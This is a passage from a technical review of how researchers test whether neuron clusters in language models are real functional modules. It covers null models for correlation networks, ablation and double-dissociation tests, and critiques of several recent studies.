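Li and colleagues also define two nulls that would test the correlations more directly, but they report no results from either. One is phase randomisation, applied to each head separately. As in the brain studies, this removes the real correlations between heads, which makes the null very easy to exceed. They also say that the procedure preserves the distribution of each head's values, but standard phase randomisation makes those values roughly normal. A head that is inactive on most tokens and very active on a few would lose this pattern.

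The other is edge swapping, which replaces two links, such as A–B and C–D, with A–D and C–B. Every node keeps its number of links, and many swaps randomise the rest of the network. Edge swapping is based on the configuration model, which MacMahon and Garlaschelli describe as the most popular null model for networks whose links are either present or absent. It suits networks in which any link can exist without affecting the others, such as phone calls between people.

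Links based on correlations are different, because two strong correlations among three neurons limit the third. In the earlier example, neurons 1, 2 and 3 form one group and 4, 5 and 6 another, with every pair within a group linked and no links between groups. Replacing the links 1–2 and 4–5 with 1–5 and 2–4 turns the two groups into a ring of six. Each neuron still has two links, but Q falls from 0.5 to 1/6. If linked neurons correlate at 0.8 and unlinked ones at 0, no data could produce the ring.

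There are 70 ways to give each of six neurons exactly two links. Ten consist of two groups of three, and the other 60 are rings. If edge swapping samples them evenly, only one random network in seven has a Q as high as the real one. With correlations of 0.8, however, only the ten arrangements with two groups are possible, and every one has a Q of 0.5. Edge swapping would give a p value of 0.14 when the correct value is 1. In a layer with hundreds of neurons, the same error could easily make an unsurprising Q appear highly significant.

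Edge swapping has a second problem when the graph links every positively correlated pair. If all the correlations are positive, every pair is linked and no swap is possible, so the random networks are identical to the real one. Keeping only the strongest correlations allows swaps but brings back the distortions of thresholding.

### Clusters of weight matrices and cognitive skills

Bhandari, Chen and Gao (2025), in *Unraveling the cognitive patterns of Large Language Models through module communities*, studied three related language models, Llama, Llama-Chat and Vicuna. The paper's "modules" are individual weight matrices, such as the one that produces attention queries in a particular layer. The researchers pruned the models separately for 174 sets of multiple-choice questions and recorded how much of each matrix survived. ChatGPT 3.5 listed which of 53 cognitive skills each question required.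 They combined these lists with the pruning results to give each matrix a skill profile, then measured the similarity between two matrices as the dot product of their profiles.

They ran Louvain 100 times and grouped the matrices that often ended up together. This reduces the effect of the algorithm's random choices, but an arbitrary division can also be stable. They evaluated the clusters with a chi-square test and did not compare them with clusters in random networks. The skill profiles differed between clusters (p < 0.05), but this is weak evidence because the clusters were derived from those profiles, so the test would nearly always give a positive result.

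A correlation-preserving null would suit these data well. Bhandari and colleagues prove that their similarity matrix is positive semidefinite, so the similarities constrain one another as correlations do. They also build the matrix by multiplying a table by its transpose, as the HQS algorithm does.

Two of their other tests use fairer comparisons, and both gave negative results. They clustered the skills by the matrices each skill relied on, then compared the clusters with standard categories such as memory and language. The two scores that correct for chance agreement ranged from about −0.05 to 0.10, where 0 is chance level.

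They also fine-tuned only the matrices in a cluster, using questions that matched its skills. As a control, they fine-tuned an equally large set in which each matrix was replaced with one of the same type one or two layers away. Accuracy did not differ significantly between the two, and fine-tuning all the matrices worked best. Because the control matrices were so near the ones they replaced, they may have had similar functions, which would make a difference hard to detect.

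### Removing functional networks and hubs

Other studies test groups of neurons by switching them off. *Brain-Inspired Exploration of Functional Networks and Key Neurons in Large Language Models* (Liu, Gao and colleagues, 2025) used independent component analysis, which splits activity into signals that are as independent as possible. The paper calls the neurons that contribute most to a signal a functional network. The user chooses the number of signals, so finding ten networks is not evidence that ten exist.

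To see whether the networks recur, they extracted ten networks from 100 texts and looked for similar ones in 100 other texts. They counted two networks as similar if more than 20% of their combined neurons were in both, a threshold they based on experience and visual inspection. This is far above chance for small sets, since two random sets of 37 neurons from GPT-2's 9,216 would overlap by about 0.2%. But if a few neurons always have unusually large outputs, they could appear in many networks without forming a group.

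The matches also became rarer in larger models. Liu and colleagues looked for each of the ten networks in four types of text, for a total of 40 combinations. They found at least one match in 39 of these for GPT-2, 17 for Qwen2.5-3B and six for ChatGLM3-6B. They suggest that larger models divide their functions more finely and need more than ten components. The larger models may instead have fewer stable networks, and these counts are consistent with both explanations.

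In GPT-2, they compared switching off all ten networks, which together make up less than 2% of the neurons, with switching off a random 15% of the neurons. The table shows accuracy on three of their eight tasks.

| Task | All neurons | Random 15% off | Ten networks off |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sentiment of film reviews | 0.916 | 0.908 | 0.544 |
| Topics of news articles | 0.861 | 0.849 | 0.556 |
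| Recognising paraphrases | 0.794 | 0.794 | 0.738 |

The neurons in these networks clearly matter, because removing a random 2% of neurons did not do the same damage. But this control does not show that they matter as a group. The method favours neurons whose outputs vary a lot, and removing such neurons could be harmful whichever network they belong to. The effect of removal also varied widely between networks. On news topics, switching off one network of 36 neurons reduced accuracy to 0.575, while switching off another of 72 neurons reduced it only to 0.847.

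Zheng, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Neural Topology of Large Language Models*, used a better control. They correlated the neurons in a layer over passages of 256 to 1,024 tokens and identified hubs, the neurons with the strongest overall connections. In five Qwen2.5 models, they then switched off 1% of the neurons in a middle layer and measured accuracy on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test. Switching off random neurons lowered accuracy by less than 1%, switching off the most active neurons lowered it by at least 20%, and switching off the hubs lowered it by 45% to 70%. In every model, accuracy fell further without the hubs than without the most active neurons, so high activity alone does not explain why the hubs matter.

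Zheng and colleagues studied hubs rather than clusters and say they have not yet examined modularity, but their results are relevant to the choice of null. Of the 50 strongest hubs in an average over many passages, nearly 40 were hubs in every passage. Some neurons are therefore consistently more connected than others, so a test for clusters in such a layer would need a strength-preserving null as well as the HQS null.

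### Comparing one clustering method with another

Yu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Decoupled Function Modules in Large Language Models*, grouped neurons and texts together, so each module is a set of neurons and the texts that activate them most. They used all layers of three Qwen2.5 models and chose the number of modules in advance. Their algorithm maximises the product of the average activation inside the modules and a score that favours modules of similar size. They rescaled each neuron's activations, so an average of 0.7 means 0.7 standard deviations above the neuron's usual level.

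They compared their algorithm with five other clustering methods. For ten modules in the 7-billion-parameter model, the average activation was 0.702, compared with 0.639 for the best of the other methods. They also trained a simple classifier to predict a text's category from the average activation of each module. It was right 75.4% of the time, compared with 73.4% for the best alternative. These results show that the algorithm clusters somewhat better than the other methods, but not that the model has modules, since all six methods would divide any data they received.

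A rough calculation shows how much activation a layer without groups could produce. Suppose 14 independent, normally distributed signals vary from text to text, and every neuron follows its own random mixture of them. There are then no groups of neurons or texts. Dividing both into K equal modules can still give an average activation of about

m² × K / [(K − 1) × 3.68]

where m is the average value of the highest of K random normal numbers, and 3.68 is the average length of a vector of 14 such numbers.

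| Modules (K) | Reported by Yu and colleagues | No groups, 14 signals |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 5 | 0.445 | 0.46 |
| 10 | 0.702 | 0.72 |
| 15 | 0.870 | 0.88 |

The number 14 was chosen to fit, but that single choice reproduces all three values. The activation scores alone are therefore not evidence of groups. A model with real groups could also produce these values, so the fit does not prove that the modules are artificial. The next step would be to measure the effective dimension of the real activations and see whether it is close to 14.

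### Correlations between units of the residual stream

*Dynamics of the Transformer Residual Stream* (2026) comes closest to the problem of clustering neurons by their correlations. It correlates all 4,096 units of the residual stream across 1,000 samples, at 64 points inside each model. At each point, it links every unit to the 20 others most strongly correlated with that unit, positively or negatively, and runs several clustering methods on the resulting graph.

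Every unit gets at least 20 links under this rule, even if it is unrelated to all the others. With 1,000 independent samples, chance correlations have a standard deviation of about 0.03. The 20 strongest of 4,095 would all be above roughly 0.09, so the graph would have a full set of links even if every correlation were noise. The paper uses 5,000 permutations to test how its clusters relate to the way one layer's activity influences the next, not whether the clusters exceed what the correlations would produce.

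An HQS test would be easy to add, as long as the researcher also kept only each unit's 20 strongest correlations in the random matrices, so that this selection affected the real and random graphs alike.

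## Whether a surprising cluster is a functional module

If a cluster scores higher than anything the same search finds in random matrices from the HQS and strength-preserving nulls, that is good evidence that its neurons are unusually correlated, but it reveals little about what they do. A functional module is a group of neurons, or a subspace (a set of directions in a layer's activity), whose removal impairs one function and spares others. Correlations alone cannot establish the effect of removal, so the researcher has to intervene in the network.

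### Other explanations for a cluster

Neurons can be active together because they respond to the same input, even if they affect the output in different ways. For example, neurons that respond to computer code would correlate, although some might help close brackets and others choose variable names. Lange and colleagues found this kind of mismatch between input response and effect on the output in their small image networks.

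The choice of text also affects which clusters appear. Suppose a group of neurons have outputs two standard deviations higher on code than on other text, and are otherwise uncorrelated. Any two of them correlate at about 0.43 if a quarter of the tokens are code, but at about 0.04 if only 1% are, so the same network would produce an obvious cluster only on the first text. Prompts written from a few templates can have the same effect, because neurons that respond to the wording of one template will all be active on the same prompts.

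A cluster can also consist of near copies of one neuron. Suppose a layer has 100 neurons, made up of ten identical copies of each of ten feature detectors. Switching off one cluster removes a feature, while switching off ten random neurons usually leaves several detectors for every feature. The cluster would therefore pass an ablation test, even though its neurons all detect the same feature instead of dividing up a task. Whether to call this a module is partly a matter of definition.

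### Ablation and double dissociation

Ablation means disabling a group of neurons and measuring which abilities get worse. The researcher can set the neurons' outputs to 0, to their average, or to their values on a different prompt.

If removing a cluster lowers accuracy on one task, that is only weak evidence that the cluster is a module for that task, because the task may be more fragile than others. Neuroscientists therefore look for a double dissociation, in which removing group A impairs task A but not task B, and removing group B does the reverse. Many ablation studies don't test for this. Liu and colleagues kept some of their functional networks, switched off the other neurons, and matched the original performance with less than a tenth of the neurons. This is evidence that the neurons they kept matter, but it doesn't show that any one network has a particular function.

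Even a double dissociation can wrongly suggest separate modules. Plaut (1995), in *Double Dissociation Without Modularity*, trained a network to map written words to their meanings. Damage to one set of connections mainly affected abstract words, and damage to another mainly affected concrete words, although the network had no separate module for either. *Why Double Dissociations Don't Mean Much* reports apparent double dissociations in a network with a single mechanism and attributes them to the tails of an ordinary bell curve.

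A search through many lesions can find an apparent double dissociation by chance, just as a search through many divisions of a random graph can find one that looks modular. Suppose random damage affects two tasks equally on average, and the difference between the two drops in accuracy has a standard deviation of 5 percentage points. Among 1,000 random lesions, the most extreme lesion in each direction would show a difference of about 16 points. Reported alone, those two lesions would look like strong evidence of modules. It is therefore important to choose the groups before seeing the ablation results and to compare them with random groups of the same size. Chater argues that double dissociation is not, in general, a reliable guide to cognitive structure, and that each case needs support from other evidence.

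Hod, Filan and colleagues (2021), in *Quantifying Local Specialization in Deep Neural Networks*, tested clusters of neurons in image classifiers. They formed some clusterings from the network's weights and others from squared rank correlations between activations. They then switched off each cluster's neurons in a single layer and compared the drop in performance with the drops from switching off 19 random groups of the same size in that layer.

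The clusters were unusually damaging more often than chance would produce, but their average damage did not always exceed that of random groups. This can happen if a few clusters matter a great deal and most do not. The result modestly supports treating correlation clusters as candidate functional modules. It does not establish that they are modules, because the test measured overall performance and the random groups did not control for redundant copies.

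### Goodfire's neuron communities

Shilov, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models*, searched for groups of neurons by their effects on the output. Most of the team work at Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of AI models. They used ten million prompts and Llama-3.1-8B, and proceeded in four steps:

1. For each prompt, estimate how much each neuron influences the model's preferred next token. The estimate is the size of the neuron's output multiplied by the gradient of the token's log probability. Keep the top five neurons in each layer.
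2. Count how often each pair of neurons makes this list on the same prompt, and convert the count to a z score that corrects for how often each neuron makes the list at all.
3. Link pairs with a z score of at least 8 and a count of at least 5, and divide the resulting graph with the Leiden algorithm at six levels of detail.
4. Test the groups by ablation on new prompts.

The correction in step 2 resembles a strength-preserving null. If one neuron makes the list on 10,000 of the ten million prompts and another on 20,000, they would share about 20 prompts by chance, with a standard deviation of about 4.5. A z score of 8 would then require about 56 shared prompts. But these links come from attributions (estimates of influence on the output) rather than activation correlations, so the resulting groups are not clusters in the sense used so far.

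The ablation tests measure how much the model's next-token probabilities change, using the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which is 0 when nothing changes. A group counts as necessary if removing it causes a divergence of at least 0.7. It counts as sufficient if the divergence stays at or below 0.2 when the group remains and nearly all the other feed-forward neurons in the same layers are off. A few neurons that are important on more than 20% of prompts always stay on. Removing the whole set of layers, except for these neurons, must also cause a divergence of at least 0.7. Otherwise, a group could look sufficient because its layers did not matter.

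One group contains six neurons in six different layers and promotes words that start with a vowel after "an". Shilov and colleagues tested it on 8,000 prompts that ended in "an":

| Neurons removed from the six layers | Median KL divergence |
| --- | --- |
| The six neurons in the group | 4.99 |
| All except four always-on neurons | 3.15 |
| All except the six and the four always-on neurons | 0.053 |

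Removing six random neurons had almost no effect on most prompts. So ten of the 86,016 neurons in these layers were enough to largely preserve the prediction. The group is also quite specific, since 99.7% of the prompts on which its full version passed the tests ended in "an".

The six neurons are partly redundant. On 100 prompts, removing any one of them left the divergence between 0.06 and 0.07. Keeping only the neuron in layer 14 gave a divergence of 0.68, compared with 4.56 when all six were off, and also keeping the neuron in layer 5 lowered it to 0.07. Shilov and colleagues call this redundant voting. But in another group, which copies names from earlier in the text, removing a single neuron raised the divergence from 0.05 to 7.37.

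Groups of up to 128 neurons explained 10.3% of the held-out prompts. A prompt counts as explained if a group accounts for the contribution of just one layer while attention and all the other layers work normally, so the groups do not fully explain one prediction in ten. Coverage was 8.7% when a group had to account for at least four layers at once, and 3.3% for at least twelve. Most of the functions are small. Of the groups that Shilov and colleagues classified, 62% complete common phrases or suppress particular words, and under 4% perform retrieval or computation.

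In a separate comparison based on one million prompts, they also exchanged neurons between groups within each layer, preserving each group's size and layers and how often each neuron appeared. The shuffled groups still explained 2.9% of prompts, compared with 9.9% for the original groups. Some of the coverage therefore does not depend on which neurons are grouped together, perhaps because one influential neuron is sometimes enough for a group to pass.

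In the same comparison, groups built from activations without gradients explained only 2.5% to 2.7%. This is a reason for caution about treating neurons that are active together as a functional group. The method used only the top five neurons per layer at the last token of each prompt, so it did not test correlation clusters directly.

### Four task domains in large language models

In *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (Han, Andreas and colleagues, 2026), the groups correspond to much broader abilities. The study used 46 tasks in four domains, each supported by a different network in the human brain: language, formal reasoning (arithmetic, logic and code), physical reasoning and social reasoning. The six models had 24 to 123 billion parameters.

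Each task consisted of pairs of nearly identical prompts with different answers, such as "132 − 129 =" and "130 − 129 =". For every neuron, Han and colleagues multiplied the difference between its two activations by a gradient that measured its influence on the answer. They then selected the top 0.1% of neurons for each task and calculated the overlap between two tasks as the number of neurons on both lists divided by the number on at least one.

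The overlap averaged 12.9% within domains and 3.0% between them. Two tasks in the same domain therefore shared roughly 23% of their top neurons, and two in different domains shared about 6%. Random lists of this length would share about 0.1%, so the domains are far from completely separate. When the researchers clustered the tasks by overlap, the four groups agreed well with the four domains, with an adjusted Rand index of 0.78 (0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement).

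Tasks in the same domain could cluster together just because they use similar words. Han and colleagues therefore repeated the clustering with four measures of how similar the prompts were. The best measure, which used a neural network to compare the meanings of sentences, gave an index of 0.39, while the model's own input embeddings gave 0.04. Similar wording therefore may explain a good part of the result, but not all of it. After they accounted for sentence similarity, sharing a domain increased the overlap between two tasks by only 0.14 standard deviations, though the increase was still significant.

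They also analysed GPT-2, which solves the language tasks but almost none of the others. It had a clear division between language and the rest, but not between the three types of reasoning. They conclude that the domains appear only when a model can solve the tasks. This control is weaker than it looks, because the method depends on differences between the two prompts in a pair. GPT-2 mostly preferred the same answer for both, so there was little signal for it to detect.

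To test function, they switched the top neurons for one task to the values that favoured the wrong answer while the model worked on another task. Accuracy fell by an average of 25.9 percentage points when both tasks came from the same domain and by 2.5 points otherwise. The size of the effect depends heavily on the method. These are the drops for one of the six models, Qwen2.5-32B, in percentage points:

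| Domain of the removed neurons | Wrong-answer values: same domain / others | Average values: same domain / others |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Language | 19.6 / 0.4 | 6.2 / 0.6 |
| Formal reasoning | 32.9 / 2.7 | 8.0 / 0.6 |
| Physical reasoning | 14.9 / 3.6 | 1.8 / 0.6 |
| Social reasoning | 5.6 / 1.5 | 1.9 / 0.6 |

Replacing activations with average values has much smaller effects, but they are still selective. The larger drops probably come from putting misleading information into neurons that the tasks share. The tasks could share some of these neurons because their answers have the same form. Many of the formal tasks have numeric answers, for example, and neurons that help write numbers would matter in all of those tasks, whatever the reasoning. Controlling for prompt similarity does not rule this out.

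The evidence for a module is strongest for language, since removing its neurons hardly affected the other domains and removing the other domains' neurons hardly affected language. The evidence is weakest for social reasoning, where the differences across the six models were in the expected direction but not statistically significant (p = 0.07 and 0.15).

### Modules without specialised neurons

Both of these studies looked for modules made of whole neurons. But a function can also depend on a direction in a layer's activity to which many neurons contribute. Saha, Bergen and Khosla (2026), in *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest*, distinguish three levels of modularity:

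- Unit modularity means that separate sets of neurons support the two functions.
- Orthogonal modularity means that the functions occupy separate subspaces after a rotation of the layer's activity.
- Linear modularity also allows the transformation to stretch and skew the activity, within limits.

Each level includes the one before it. To measure how well two functions separate, they remove each subspace in turn and calculate a double dissociation index. The index is the smaller of the two drops on the intended tasks minus the larger of the two drops on the other tasks, or 0 if the result is negative. Suppose removing subspace A lowers the score on task A by 60 points and on task B by 10, while removing subspace B lowers the score on task B by 50 points and on task A by 5. The index is then 0.50 − 0.10 = 0.40.

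They trained recurrent networks, which process their input step by step, on 11 simple tasks. Each network had 256 neurons and one of two activation functions, softplus (whose output is always positive) or tanh (whose output lies between −1 and 1). The table shows the index for two tasks that share no computation. One is to respond in the direction opposite to a stimulus, and the other is to report the stronger of two stimuli.

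| Level | Softplus network | Tanh network |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Unit | 0.59 | 0.00 |
| Orthogonal | 0.73 | 0.37 |
| Linear | 0.70 | 0.47 |

In the softplus network, 74% of neurons were specialised for one of the two tasks. In the tanh network only 30% were, and removing them did as much damage to the wrong task as to the right one. A more thorough search for sets of neurons raised the tanh index only to 0.08. Yet the two functions were clearly separable after a rotation. (The linear score for softplus should be at least as high as the orthogonal one, because every rotation is also a linear map. That it is lower suggests the search did not find the best solution.)

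A flexible enough search might separate any two functions, so Saha and colleagues tested for this in networks trained on two other tasks, judging motion and judging colour. The learned maps had an average index of 0.26, compared with about 0.001 for random maps with the same amount of stretching and 0.01 for maps learned from shuffled answers. In the 11-task networks, pairs of tasks that share their main computation never scored above about 0.05. These results are good evidence that the separation comes from the network rather than from the search.

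Their evidence for image and language models is weaker. They found subspaces for content and style, and for meaning and grammar, but tested them by checking which images or sentences were close together in each subspace. This test can show that the information is separable, but not that the network uses it separately.

The recurrent networks show that a lack of neuron clusters is not evidence of a lack of modules. To see why, suppose we randomly rotate the activity of a layer with 50 obvious clusters, then rotate the next layer's weights to match. The network's outputs stay exactly the same, and the 50 functions remain as separable as before. But the new correlation matrix is essentially a draw from the spectrum-preserving null, so a test for clusters of neurons would find nothing unusual.

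### Information without dedicated neurons

The opposite mistake is to infer a module because a researcher can read information out of a layer. In the motion and colour networks, Saha and colleagues found one direction that predicted the strength of the motion and another that predicted the strength of the colour (R² of about 0.77 for each). Removing either direction changed accuracy by less than half a percentage point.

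*Decodable but Not Detachable* (Armstrong, Ayoobi and Mukherjee, 2026) reports a similar finding for academic subjects in three language models of 1.5 to 7 billion parameters. A simple classifier using a model's activations identified a question's subject as quantitative, biomedical, humanities and social sciences, or elementary science with more than 85% accuracy. The researchers then measured how each neuron's average activity was divided among the four subjects, and did the same for English, Spanish, Chinese and computer code.

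None of the 939,008 neurons had more than 60% of its activity in one subject. When the categories were languages and code instead of subjects, between 0.65% and 1.14% of neurons had more than 60% of their activity in one category. Removing the 2% of neurons most selective for a subject hurt performance on that subject at most 2.4 times as much as on the others, after subtracting the effect of removing random neurons.

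For languages and code, nearly all the extra damage was to the intended domain. The most extreme case was Chinese in Mistral-7B, where the average loss per token rose by 8.58 nats, meaning the typical probability of the correct next token fell by a factor of about 5,000. The same removal had almost no effect on English.

Armstrong and colleagues conclude that dedicated neurons develop only where the training data is divided at the token level. Chinese and English text consist of different tokens, whereas biology and physics questions mostly use the same ones. This is plausible, but the 60% threshold also favours languages. To reach it, a neuron must be at least 4.5 times as active on one domain as on the average of the other three. Activity is averaged over all tokens, and most tokens in a biology question are ordinary English words, so a neuron that responded strongly to a few biological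 terms could easily miss the threshold.

It's also debatable how selective damage must be to indicate a module. Armstrong and colleagues found ratios of up to 2.4 for subjects and describe the pattern as flat, but Han and colleagues found ratios of 2.1 and 4.0 for social reasoning and count it as part of a modular architecture. Because Armstrong and colleagues removed only whole neurons, the subjects could still have separate subspaces like those in the tanh network.

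Removing the code neurons also lowered accuracy on school mathematics problems by 16 to 24 percentage points more than removing random neurons did, so these neurons are not only for code. A researcher who named the group after the text that activates it would have missed this.

If the recorded text contained several languages, neurons that respond to Chinese would all be active on the same passages and would very likely form a cluster that is also a functional module. Neurons that respond slightly more to biology than to physics would also correlate, though more weakly. With enough tokens, that correlation could be statistically significant even if no group of neurons were dedicated to biology.

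### Whether ablation makes the null comparison unnecessary

One could argue that researchers should skip the null models and use ablation instead. If removing a group of neurons selectively impairs arithmetic, the group matters for arithmetic whether or not its correlations are surprising, and a small p value for Q does not make a group a functional module when removing it has no selective effect. Testing correlations first can also exclude real modules. The six "an" neurons are all in different layers, so the correlation matrix of a single layer cannot contain them as a cluster.

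Ablation needs candidate clusters because there are more than 10²² ways to choose six neurons from one layer of Llama-3.1-8B, too many to test. Correlation-based candidates are easy to obtain because they require only recorded activations, and the researcher does not have to decide in advance which functions to look for. Attributions seem to be a better source when the aim is to explain particular predictions, since their coverage was 9.9%, compared with less than 3% for activations alone. No study has yet compared the two using full correlation matrices.

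The null comparison is useful but optional when a researcher is only choosing clusters to ablate. A false positive leads only to a wasted ablation, so a lenient threshold is acceptable. The comparison is essential for claiming that a layer's activity divides into clusters. A few groups that pass ablation tests do not establish this, because they could be exceptions in a layer without any general division.

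Ablation can also make a cluster with an arbitrary boundary look like a functional module. In the earlier layer with one shared signal, the search put the 634 most strongly driven neurons into one cluster. Suppose the network uses that signal to keep its text formal. Removing them would probably make the text less formal and leave other abilities intact, so the cluster would pass as a module. Removing the top 500 or the top 700 would do nearly the same, so the boundary would be arbitrary even though the function is real. A strength-preserving null would have revealed this before any ablation. Without a null model, the researcher can test the boundary by moving it and repeating the ablation.
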